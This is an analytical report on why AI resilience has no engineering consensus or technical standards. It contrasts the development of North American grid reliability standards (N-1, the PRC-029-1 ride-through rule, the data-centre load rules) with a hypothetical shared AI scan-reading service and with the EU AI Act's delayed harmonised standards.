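# Missing engineering consensus and technical standards for AI resilience

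## What a technical standard needs before it can be written

A technical standard is a published set of requirements for checking a product, a system or an organisation. Standards cover bolt threads, the strength of crash barriers and how laboratories keep their records. Some deal with resilience, a system's ability to keep delivering an essential service through a disturbance or to restore it quickly. Electricity grids have unusually well developed resilience standards, which limit how far voltage may fall and for how many seconds, and specify which accidents a network must survive.

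AI resilience is the ability of services that depend on AI systems to keep working when those systems fail. A hospital that uses AI to sort its scans, for example, should still be able to treat patients when the AI fails. Nobody has yet written a standard for this that resembles those for the electricity grid. Grid engineers can set limits in volts, hertz and seconds because they largely agree on what counts as a failure and how to test for one. The people who build and study AI systems have no such agreement, at least about the failures that matter most. A regulator who wants resilient services must either wait for them to agree or set looser requirements without numerical limits in the meantime.

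### How a standard gets written, and how it becomes law

Committees of people from industry, government and universities write most standards. They draft a text, circulate it, answer the comments and redraft. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treats consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantive issues from any important interest group, but does not require unanimity. A standard is voluntary until a contract, regulator or legislature requires people to follow it.

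The North American grid has an established process for turning a draft standard into law. Congress created it in August 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, according to FERC's *NOPR RM24-8 supporting statement* (2025). Under that section, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, certified a private body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to develop and enforce reliability standards. According to Texas RE, NERC's regional counterpart in Texas, an interested party files a request, industry drafts the standard, comments on it and votes on it, and the text then goes to NERC's board and finally to FERC.

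NERC measures agreement with a weighted ballot. Voters are divided into ten equally weighted segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. In the hypothetical figures of NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), one segment has 250 transmission owners in the ballot pool and another has 10 regional grid operators, so one operator's vote counts for much more than one owner's. A draft passes if it wins more than two thirds of the weighted vote and more than 75% of the pool returns a ballot. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), no two interests may dominate the process and no single interest may defeat a matter. A pass means that most of the companies that will have to follow the standard, along with some of their customers and regulators, find it acceptable, but the ballot doesn't check whether the engineering is right.

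FERC can then approve the standard, approve it and order changes, ask for more information, or send it back, according to a 2007 FERC document. Approval makes the standard mandatory. FERC can also start the process itself. In 2023 it ordered NERC to write standards for solar, wind and battery plants, and NERC filed the second batch, of five standards, in November 2025 (FERC, 2026).

The pace of standard-setting varies a great deal. Since 2022 NERC has analysed cases in which data centres and similar loads dropped off the grid in ways that planning studies had not predicted (NERC, *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting*, 2026). In July 2026 FERC ordered mandatory standards for such loads (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). By mid-October a draft had passed its final industry ballot. It covers computational loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts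 or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

Four months from order to filing is very quick. It must have helped that an AI data centre matters to the grid only as electrical demand, which existing units can measure. By contrast, a revised standard on physical attacks against substations took three and a half years to get from FERC's order to NERC's board. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how NERC is now trying to shorten the whole procedure with a twice-yearly ranking of projects, pools of experts and a simpler ballot.

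### Four parts, and how the grid fills them

A technical requirement either specifies the design itself, such as the grade of steel to use, or sets a limit on a measurable quantity. The second kind needs four things: an agreed definition of which events count as failures, a quantity that someone can measure, a test method that gives about the same result when different competent people apply it to the same system, and a threshold that separates a pass from a fail.

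The grid's N-1 planning criterion has all four. It requires that a network of N major elements (lines, transformers and generators) be able to lose any one of them without starting a cascade. The criterion is in TPL-001, NERC's transmission planning standard. A new version of the standard was up for a vote in spring 2026, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026).

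The failure here is the cascade. One line drops out, the current it carried shifts to its neighbours, some of those overload and drop out too, and the process runs on until a wide area has no power. The quantities are the flow on each surviving element and the voltage at each point of the network. To test a plan, an engineer takes a computer model of the grid under some demanding condition, say a hot afternoon when everyone has the air conditioning on, deletes one element, recalculates all the flows and voltages, puts the element back and goes on to the next. Write $F_j^{(i)}$ for the flow on element $j$ after element $i$ has gone, $R_j$ for the most that element $j$ can safely carry, and $V_k^{(i)}$ for the voltage at point $k$. In simplified form, the plan passes if

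$$F_j^{(i)} \le R_j \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\min} \le V_k^{(i)} \le V_{\max}$$

for every lost element $i$, every survivor $j$ and every point $k$. (Planners also simulate the seconds just after a fault, to see whether the generators stay in step with each other.) A network of 10,000 elements needs 10,000 runs, which is no great burden for a computer. Testing every pair of losses would take about 50 million, and a grid that survived them all would cost far more to build.

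Physics largely determines how much load a power line can carry. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags towards the trees. Engineers can disagree about the safety margin, but they have no need to debate how much aluminium stretches when it heats up.

Even so, grid standards are less uniform than the formula suggests. The substation standard, CIP-014, addresses a similar problem on a larger scale, which is whether an attack that knocked out a whole substation could cause instability or a cascade. NERC reviewed companies' assessments, found them inconsistent, and concluded that companies needed a consistent way to document and justify their study criteria and thresholds. Companies that agreed a cascade was a failure were still testing for it in different ways. During the revision, some commenters wanted everyone to simulate a three-phase fault, generally the most severe kind of short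 circuit. The drafters agreed that it usually is, but noted that other faults are sometimes worse and let each owner justify its own choice. Under the new version, an owner must have a written method with criteria for interpreting the results, but can partly decide what those criteria are.

A threshold can also become outdated when technology changes. NERC used to require reports of lost generation only above levels that suited large conventional power stations. Several widespread losses of solar power fell below those levels, and NERC had to rely on voluntary reports until it drafted a new category of event.

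### The same four parts for an AI service that many hospitals share

Suppose one company runs an AI service that reads emergency head scans for 200 hospitals and moves likely bleeds to the front of the radiologists' queue. A resilience standard modelled on N-1 would roughly require that hospitals can still give emergency care if any one shared AI service fails.

If the service stops answering, much of the form is easy to fill in. Everyone can agree that this is a failure. A hospital can count the minutes without an answer, and it can run a drill by switching the service off for a shift and recording how much longer patients with a bleed wait for a radiologist. The limit is harder to set because a large teaching hospital and a small rural one will cope differently, but doctors know roughly how fast a bleed becomes dangerous and could settle on a figure after some debate.

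Now suppose the company updates its model one night, and from the next morning the service misses a certain kind of small bleed a little more often in all 200 hospitals, without triggering an alarm. A single missed bleed isn't enough to call this a failure, since radiologists miss them too. The harm comes from the same mistake happening in many hospitals on the same day, and no single hospital sees enough cases to notice the pattern. Researchers can measure how much several systems share their errors, but those measurements don't settle how much sharing counts as a failure.

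The test method is just as hard to specify. A tester could run the service on a few thousand scans with known diagnoses, but another tester using scans from older patients or different machines would get a different miss rate from the same model, even if both did the job properly. Neither figure would show whether the radiologists catch the mistakes or have come to rely on the queue, and the company may change the model the week after the test. No physical sign like a sagging line sets the limit. Some rate of misses has to be acceptable, and choosing it means deciding how many patients may come to harm.

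| Part | Grid, N-1 | AI service stops answering | AI service gives worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | A cascade | No answer when a hospital needs one | Empty: no agreed line between ordinary error and failure |
| Measurable quantity | Flows and voltages | Minutes without service, extra waiting time | Partly filled: miss rates on scans with a known diagnosis |
| Test method | Delete each element in a network model | A drill with the service switched off | Empty: results change with the scans, the staff and the model version |
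| Threshold | Equipment ratings and voltage limits | Open to argument, with medical evidence to argue from | Empty |

The table leaves out a more basic difficulty. N-1 works because everybody knows what one element is, but it is unclear what counts as one element for AI services. Two hospitals may buy from competing companies whose products run on the same underlying model in the same data centre. Those hospitals have two independent services if the element is the product, but only one if it is the model or the building.

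### Requirements on means, on outcomes and on process

Regulators can also write outcome-based or process-based requirements. An outcome-based requirement states the result and lets the regulated party choose the means. A process-based requirement obliges a company to plan, assess, document and review in a set way, without fixing the result. These categories overlap with technically specified requirements. N-1, for example, specifies a quantity, a test and a limit, but it is also an outcome-based requirement because planners can choose to meet it with a new line or a bigger transformer. It differs from a vaguer outcome-based requirement, such as "keep the grid reliable", because two people can run the test and get about the same answer.

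*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the standard account of when to use each kind of rule. It divides a company's activity into planning, acting and output, and sorts rules by the stage at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes the action, a performance-based rule prescribes the output, and a management-based rule, the paper's name for a process rule, prescribes the planning. In this model, the best kind of rule depends on how similar the regulated companies are and how much it costs the government to measure results.

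Where companies run similar operations with stable technology, the government can work out one good method and require everyone to use it. Where results are easy to measure, it does better to set a target and let each company find the least costly way to meet it. Where companies differ and results are hard to measure, neither approach works well, and Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for process rules, which make companies examine their risks by requiring them to plan. They reason that companies know more about their own risks than the government does, but lack the motive to act on that knowledge or reveal it.

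Their example is food safety. US inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that was poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry companies to identify the hazards at every stage of production, pick the critical points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, plan what to do if the limit wasn't met, and keep records. The regulator could not fill in the four parts for every plant, so it made each plant do so, including choosing its own limits, and show how it had done it. NERC's new substation standard takes a similar approach within a highly technical rulebook.

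By these criteria, process rules suit the hospital service, at least for its subtler errors, because hospitals differ, AI models change every few months, and the harm is expensive to measure. But a process rule still needs a rough definition of failure, since Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government has a general understanding of what it wants to achieve, even if it cannot measure it. They also call the benefits of process rules potential, because they appear only if the regulator can get companies to take the public goal seriously and carry out their plans. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, requires companies to write plans for reducing their use of the chemicals and to have a certified planner approve them, but does not require companies to follow the plans.

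A committee of the US National Academies objected to the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" because people used them so loosely that they obscured the choice between types of rule. Its report, the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), began as a comparison of the two types for the federal pipeline regulator. That regulator, for instance, called its rules on pipeline integrity performance-based, although they require operators to run a management programme and set no level of performance to reach. Coglianese sat on the committee, so its objection is better read as a repair of the older scheme than as an attack on it.

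The committee replaced the labels with two separate choices. A rule can require a means or an end, and it can address one contributor to a problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro).

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular type of valve | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| Macro | Set up and run a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

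This matters for anyone who proposes "outcome-based" rules for AI. The evacuation rule and the workplace rule both name an outcome, but an inspector can test an evacuation with a stopwatch before anyone gets hurt, while regulators enforce the workplace rule's general duty mostly through penalties after an accident. The difference matters more when the accidents are rare catastrophes. According to the Transportation Research Board report, a regulator can seldom tell from incident data whether such a risk has fallen, and near misses may not track it closely enough to support an enforceable target. The committee also complained that claims about the merits of each type of rule are too often anecdotal, with little systematic research to support them. It advised regulators to consider combining types, and warned that management rules may work poorly where the regulator lacks the staff and skill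 to check them or companies lack the capacity to comply.

### Whether agreement has to come first

One view is that consensus has to come before the standard. A committee that sets a number before agreeing on what counts as failure gives companies something to measure that may not matter, and the number is hard to remove once it is in law. NERC's procedures tend to favour this approach. JD Supra's *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development* reports that FERC approved rule changes allowing NERC's Standards Committee to end a project when the drafters clearly cannot produce a consensus-based standard. On this view, AI resilience needs years of research and incident reports before anyone drafts a limit, and the data-centre rules went through quickly because NERC had spent four years studying the events behind them.

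The opposite view is that engineers find out what they disagree about by drafting. Once a vague worry is written down, someone can object to the wording, and the drafters learn from the objection what to study. The substation standard is a fair example. According to NERC, the first draft won 11.67% of the weighted vote in 2024, the second and third won 47.37% and 57.27%, and the fourth won 79.21% in May 2026. If NERC had waited for consensus before drafting, it might still be waiting. The changes that let the committee end a hopeless project also let NERC's board direct further work on one.

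Rising votes do not prove that anyone learned anything, however. A text can gain support because the comments improved it, or because the drafters removed whatever people disliked. The compromise over which fault to simulate looks like some of both. The drafters had a sound engineering reason for allowing exceptions, but the result leaves each owner to defend its own test. The dispute over how solar, wind and battery plants should ride through a grid disturbance was a harder test of the two views, because FERC had already ordered the standard while the engineers were still arguing about the numbers.

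## The North American grid rule for solar, wind and battery plants

The argument was about ride-through, which is when a power plant stays connected and keeps supplying power while the grid's voltage or frequency is outside its normal range. Most disturbances are brief. For example, when lightning hits a line, the voltage sags over a wide area, circuit breakers disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. But if many plants stop supplying power during the sag, the grid is suddenly short of generation.

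### How a plant could follow the old rule and still stop

NERC's older standard, PRC-024, covers the protection settings that disconnect a generator when the grid strays too far from normal. It sets how long a deviation must last before the protection may act, with shorter times for larger deviations. The owner may not set the protection to disconnect the plant within those limits, which form the "no-trip zone". An auditor can check most of this by reading the settings, without waiting for a disturbance.

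This works well for conventional plants. The generator in a gas or hydroelectric plant is a heavy machine that spins in step with the grid, and it keeps supplying current when the grid's voltage drops unless something disconnects it. An engineer who knows when the protection will act can therefore predict most of how the plant will respond.

Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic devices that turn their output into alternating current matching the grid's. Most installed inverters track the grid's waveform and react to changes almost instantly, according to FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), the order that approved the new rule. A plant's response to a voltage drop depends on its programming. Some inverters stop feeding current while the voltage is low, which engineers call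 momentary cessation. The plant stays connected, so its protection settings can satisfy PRC-024 even while it delivers no current. An inverter can also lose track of the waveform and shut down, or take too long to return to full output after the voltage recovers.

NERC's *Reply Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) lists 12 events between August 2016 and March 2022 in which large numbers of inverter-based plants tripped or went into momentary cessation. The earliest was the Blue Cut fire, a wildfire in southern California. FERC later remarked that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016.

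### An order with a deadline

In 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary standard for how inverter-based plants on transmission networks should perform, including the voltages and frequencies they should ride through and for how long. In Order 901, issued on 19 October 2023, FERC declined to require NERC to adopt the standard, because nothing on the record showed that the IEEE's requirements were better than NERC's or would solve the problem. NERC could still borrow from the IEEE text.

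FERC required NERC to file a ride-through standard by 4 November 2024. Under the standard, plants would have to keep feeding current through a disturbance and could trip only to protect their own equipment. NERC could exempt existing plants that would need new hardware to comply, but FERC's order mentioned exemptions only from the voltage limits.

NERC responded with PRC-029-1, which regulates how an inverter-based plant behaves during a disturbance as well as its settings. Conventional generators stayed under PRC-024. To save time, NERC waived parts of its usual procedure and cut the comment periods to 25 days for the first draft and 15 for each of the next two. All three drafts failed at the ballot between April and August 2024. Meanwhile, two companion standards, one on installing disturbance recorders and the other on investigating unexpected losses of output, were on course to finish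 on time under the usual procedure. Companies seem to have been more willing to measure disturbances than to accept limits on how their plants behaved during them.

On 15 August 2024 NERC's board invoked Section 321 of its rules of procedure, which it can use when voters reject a standard that answers a FERC directive. NERC had written the section because FERC told it to. The board had the Standards Committee and NERC staff hold a technical conference, publish a memo on the alternatives and put a revised draft to another vote, all within 45 days. If the draft won 60% of the weighted vote, the board could consider adopting it, even without the usual two thirds.

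### What the engineers disagreed about

The conference took place on 4 and 5 September. The disagreements began with the definition of "ride-through", for which commenters had proposed ten alternatives. The organisers put four distinct versions to a straw poll of attendees. NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024) records the results.

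The most popular definition, with 68% support, described ride-through as the ability to withstand disturbances "inside defined limits" and to continue operating "as specified". Another, with 16%, required the plant to remain connected and continue operating through disturbances as defined in the reliability standards. The drafters' wording, which required the "entire" plant to continue "in its entirety", got 12%. The remaining 4% supported a version that also required the plant to keep the same equipment configuration throughout.

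NERC chose the version with 16% and shortened it. After the conference, NERC staff met with FERC staff, representatives of the Standards Committee and some of the drafters. They decided that phrases such as "defined limits" and "as specified" were too unclear for a definition that several standards would share. NERC's procedures also do not allow performance requirements in definitions. In the final wording, a plant rides through if it "remains connected and continues to operate through voltage or frequency system disturbances".

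Although 68% of the room was overruled, the definition mattered less than the poll suggests. Whether a plant passes depends on the standard's tables of limits, and people who preferred different definitions could read those tables the same way.

The limits caused a more serious dispute. The third draft set stricter frequency requirements than IEEE 2800-2022. The drafters based these on their own experience of frequency excursions and defended them as reasonable and practical. Equipment manufacturers and other companies disagreed. Many plants designed before 2014 could not meet the draft limits, and one panellist put the affected capacity at about 20 GW. Panellists also noted that the recent events NERC had presented all involved voltage, so it was odd to tighten the frequency requirements.

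They also objected to a criterion that would require plants to ride through frequency changes of up to 5 Hz per second. At that rate, a 60 Hz grid would reach 57 Hz in 0.6 seconds. The panellists complained that no study supported the figure and that nobody had shown that all parts of the network needed it.

In another straw poll, 64% of attendees wanted existing plants to stay on the PRC-024 limits, 29% wanted the IEEE limits and 6% backed the draft. For future plants, 90% chose the IEEE limits and 10% the draft. The voters were whoever attended, and many of them would presumably bear the cost of tighter limits, so the results are better evidence of what companies would accept than of what the grid needed.

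NERC replaced its stricter draft frequency limits with the IEEE limits for both old and new plants. The majority had preferred the PRC-024 limits for old plants, but NERC rejected them because they were looser than the IEEE values, which manufacturers had designed most of these plants to meet. Survey data suggested that about half as many plants would fall short of the IEEE limits as of the draft ones. For the remaining plants, NERC added a hardware exemption from the frequency limits, which went further than Order 901 had.

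The 5 Hz per second criterion stayed in. FERC later asked for comments on it and received none, perhaps because the exemption also covers this criterion and so left critics no reason to object. The criterion became part of a mandatory standard without the study its critics had asked for.

Grid standards are therefore hard to describe as simply a record of settled knowledge. Physics determines what happens when a large amount of generation is lost, but the frequency limits in PRC-029-1 were based largely on what manufacturers were already building. In its memo, NERC called the benefits of wider limits "unstudied" and weighed them against the known risk of forcing working plants off the grid. That was a sensible way to decide, but it was a judgment about cost and risk, and a different committee could have set different limits.

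The revised draft won 77.88% of the weighted vote, with 89.51% of the ballot pool taking part. This met the usual two-thirds threshold, so NERC did not need the lower one. Some companies may still have voted yes because they expected the board to act anyway. The board adopted the standard on 8 October 2024, and NERC filed it on 4 November, the deadline.

### What a plant has to do

The voltage limits below, from NERC's standard *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* (2024), give the minimum time a plant must ride through each voltage level, measured on the grid side of its main transformer.

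| Voltage, as a share of normal | Wind plants with an ordinary AC connection | Solar, batteries and other inverter-based plants |
|---|---|---|
| Above 120% | May disconnect | May disconnect |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second | 1 second |
| 105% to 110% | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% to 105% | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| 70% to 90% | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 50% to 70% | 2.5 seconds | 3 seconds |
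| 25% to 50% | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Below 25% | 0.16 seconds | 0.32 seconds |

A plant must keep running indefinitely while grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. If the frequency leaves that band but stays between 57.0 and 61.8 Hz, the plant must keep running for a total of 299 seconds in any ten-minute period. Below 57.0 Hz or above 61.8 Hz, it may trip.

Suppose a solar plant is producing 100 MW when a nearby short circuit pulls its voltage down to 40% of normal for a tenth of a second. The table requires plants to ride through 1.2 seconds at that voltage, so the plant must stay connected and feed in as much current as it can to support the grid. Once the voltage is back above 90%, the plant has one second to return to 100 MW, or to whatever the sunlight then allows. If the voltage had fallen below 10%, the plant could have blocked its current to avoid tripping, but it would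 have had to restart within five cycles (a twelfth of a second) of the voltage recovering. If there are several dips, their durations are added together over any ten-second period, and the plant may trip if that period contains more than four dips.

An owner has to show compliance both by design, through simulations and reviews of the plant's settings, and by operation, through recordings of real disturbances. A recording is hard to dispute because it shows whether the plant kept supplying current. The design check is much less settled, as engineers found when they compared experiences at a January 2026 meeting described in ESIG's *NERC PRC-029 Implementation, Experience, and Recommended Practices* (2026).

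NERC had not prescribed a type of computer model for the check. GE Vernova, a wind turbine manufacturer, told the meeting that the simpler models it releases for its turbines do not capture momentary cessation, one of the behaviours the rule is meant to prevent. More detailed models can capture it, but many existing plants have none, and building one is slow and expensive. Amin Banaie of Elevate Energy Consulting added that models rarely represent several dips in a row, because those can strain a turbine mechanically in ways an electrical model leaves out. He warned that relying too much on simulation could make performance seem acceptable when it is not, and recommended also checking the actual settings.

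Two competent engineers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same plant's design. NERC had specified the limits to a fraction of a second before the industry had a uniform way to check a design against them. By June 2026, guidance had followed on three of the standard's four requirements, according to *June 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026).

### Why a rule was possible all the same

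Throughout the dispute, the drafters and the manufacturers argued about the same quantities and could say how many hertz or seconds apart they were, so they could settle on a number. Years of recorded disturbances also made it difficult to deny that plants were failing. Manufacturers knew roughly what their hardware could withstand, and six of them were among the 21 respondents when NERC asked for evidence before the conference. Both sides could also fall back on the published limits in IEEE 2800-2022.

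The drafts failed three times even though the quantities, the recordings and the IEEE text existed before the first ballot. FERC's deadline and Section 321 forced the parties to narrow their differences within weeks. Without that pressure, the argument over frequency limits could easily have lasted another year or two.

The exemptions then dealt with the objection with the most money at stake. To get one, the owner of an existing plant has to identify the hardware that falls short, show that no software update or change of settings would fix it, and state what the plant can still do. The plant must still ride through disturbances as well as its hardware allows, and the exemption ends when the owner replaces that hardware. When the enforcement body accepts an exemption request, it confirms only that the owner has supplied all the required information. The technical standard therefore becomes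 close to a process-based requirement for the plants least able to meet its limits.

An AI regulator could copy the deadline and the exemptions fairly quickly, but the shared quantities and the recordings would be much harder to copy. For example, hospitals that share a scan-reading service have nothing like a disturbance recorder for the errors they have in common.

### Approval, and where the standard stands

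FERC approved PRC-029-1 in Order 909 on 24 July 2025, despite objections. The wind developer Ørsted asked FERC to send the standard back, arguing that the limits could delay or stop projects and leave the grid short of generation. Louisiana's utility regulator complained that the exemptions put the interests of old plants' owners ahead of reliability. The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC) objected to the drafting, arguing that the frequency requirement, read literally, obliged a plant to ride through zero voltage for an unlimited time.

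Others asked why NERC had not followed IEEE 2800-2022. The two standards share their main limits, but the IEEE standard allows more exceptions that let equipment protect itself, and commenters found it more detailed. NERC replied that its standard was deliberately stricter and that the two did not conflict. FERC left that choice to NERC and judged NERC's standard clear enough to approve. It also encouraged NERC to consider small corrections and suggested using enforcement discretion where a breach did not affect reliability.

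FERC also gave NERC 12 months to clarify what evidence an exemption needs and to consider two groups of plants that might deserve relief. The first is plants connected through high-voltage direct current lines, because some of these plants risk overheating their equipment if they meet the limits in full. The second is projects whose developers had ordered equipment before the rule existed but would not finish building in time to count as existing plants. FERC wants an assessment of how the exemptions affect reliability 18 months after the window for requesting them closes. It is due in about April 2029, so for some years nobody will know how much the exemptions have weakened the rule.

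The standard took effect on 1 October 2026 for plants on the main transmission system, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), a notice from one of NERC's regional counterparts. Smaller registered plants have until 1 January 2027 to meet the design requirements. Owners of plants on the main system have until 1 October 2027 to request exemptions. The duty to perform in real disturbances applies to older plants only as they install recorders. NERC has told its enforcement staff how to use discretion with owners who miss the design deadline, because the industry has too few qualified manufacturers and vendors to do all the work in time.

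A revision, PRC-029-2, was under way before the first version took effect. It narrowly failed a ballot in May 2026 and passed in July with 88.12%, though the New York council voted against it, according to NYSRC's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary* (2026). Henry gave 28 August as the goal for filing it. According to the engineering consultancy TRC, the revision adds a hardware exemption and has a target date of 1 October 2026, subject to FERC's approval.

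### Data centres that drop off the grid

Large data centres create the opposite problem. When the voltage sags, many of them switch to backup power to protect their computers. The grid suddenly has more generation than demand, which pushes frequency and voltage up. On 22 July 2026, protection equipment cleared a fault on the network of Dominion, a Virginia utility, as expected, but about 3.8 GW of data-centre demand still dropped off the grid, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026). *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported that it was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

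NERC had already tried softer measures, posting a draft guideline on large loads in November 2025, which received more than 800 comments, and holding a technical conference in February 2026 (NERC, 2026). That spring it drafted a Level 3 Alert, a list of "essential actions" for grid companies on modelling, studying and operating around these loads. The alert was a stopgap while NERC wrote standards, because data centres were not yet on its register of companies that must follow them.

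Six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file its first standards for computational loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC asked for near-term measures that can be refined with experience, and accepted that the plan would not be comprehensive because NERC's understanding is still developing. By contrast, FERC had required the first filing for inverter-based plants to include performance limits.

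NERC used that latitude. According to Meier, its strategy for the first phase was to concentrate on process and leave out technical specifics that were still evolving or might vary by region. The August drafts require grid companies to study each new data centre before it connects. Data-centre owners must supply models of how their sites will behave, including when they will trip, follow operating instructions from the grid operator, and record disturbances. The drafts do not require a data centre to stay connected through a voltage sag. They also cover fewer sites than first proposed. An April 2026 proposal would have covered loads from 20 MW connected at 60 kV, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The later version raised those thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV.

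The four months between FERC's order and NERC's filing therefore seem less remarkable. NERC moved quickly partly by postponing the kind of numerical limits that had caused three ballots on PRC-029-1 to fail. There is a good case for starting with the recorders and models, since they should give the next drafters better evidence. But another event like the one in Virginia could happen before any limit applies.

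A NERC working group has prepared a request for a standard that would set minimum performance for data centres during and after voltage and frequency disturbances. Its white paper recommends frequency limits specific to each of North America's large interconnected grids, and voltage limits adapted from those of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for use nationwide. The drafters would also consider separate treatment for existing sites and those with signed connection agreements, much as PRC-029-1 does for old hardware.

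Texas is further ahead. According to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026), the first facilities built to its ride-through standard were about to come online in November 2026. Cooper takes this as proof that firm rules need not slow construction, but he runs ON.energy, a vendor in this market, and the sites have yet to face a serious disturbance. Patel reported that PJM sent FERC its own proposal in November, separate from NERC's.

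In early December 2026, NERC's first data-centre standards were still awaiting FERC's approval, so none was binding. Once approved, they will give grid operators much more information about how data centres respond to a fault, but a continent-wide requirement to ride through one will have to come from the second phase, in 2027 at the earliest.

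## The European Union's missing standards for high-risk AI

The European Commission set two deadlines for standards on high-risk AI, and the standards bodies missed both. In July 2026 the EU postponed the legal duties that depend on those standards. By October the bodies had finished one of the standards the Commission had requested. It covers how a company organises its work on AI but does not set a maximum error rate for the AI.

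### A law that leaves the detail to standards

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk ones. A provider is a company or public body that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The service that reads head scans for 200 hospitals would probably count as a medical device and fall under Annex I.

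The Act states its requirements broadly. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. An inspector could not pass or fail a scan reader on those words alone. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

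European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden of proof then shifts to the authorities, who have to show that the system does not comply. Providers may ignore the standard, but they then have to prove compliance in their own way. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every provider would have to devise its own proof of compliance and every assessor would have to judge evidence that is hard to compare.

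The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and do not vote or help with drafting.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. The table matches each area to a standard and gives its status in autumn 2026. Most entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg, and later ones come from other catalogues. "EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft or planned one.

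| Area | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft out for comment since May 2026 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Transparency for users | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun August 2026, no draft listed |
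| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun August 2026, no draft listed |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft out for comment since May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Finished |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

All ten concern high-risk systems. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose AI models and points their developers to a voluntary code of practice.

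### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Act was still under negotiation, and its final text did not appear until July 2024. The committee therefore spent more than half of the available time writing the details of a law that could still change.

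JTC 21 was also slow to start on some of the ten areas. It had only recently adopted its projects on quality management and conformity assessment when ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported on them in September 2024, seven months before the deadline. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, leads the committee's group on inclusiveness. The committee had also declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context".

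In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In June the Commission replaced its request with one based on the final Act and moved the deadline to August, but the standards bodies missed that deadline too.

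That October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took two exceptional steps, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They told JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also shortened the approval procedure. Normally, a draft goes to a public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments, and the revised text then goes to a formal vote. Under the exception, a standard that does well enough in the enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version.

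Using a small drafting group of people who are already active favours organisations that can afford to keep an expert on the committee. Skipping the vote is more serious, because a standard could be published with a real fault that someone had found during the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC answered that the working groups would see each draft for final comments, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary. This addresses the concern about the drafting group better than the one about the vote. The main protection against a faulty text is now the Commission's review before citation. After citation, Parliament or a member state can still object formally.

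NERC's emergency procedure for the ride-through rule still ended in a ballot on the revised text. The European shortcut removes the later vote altogether.

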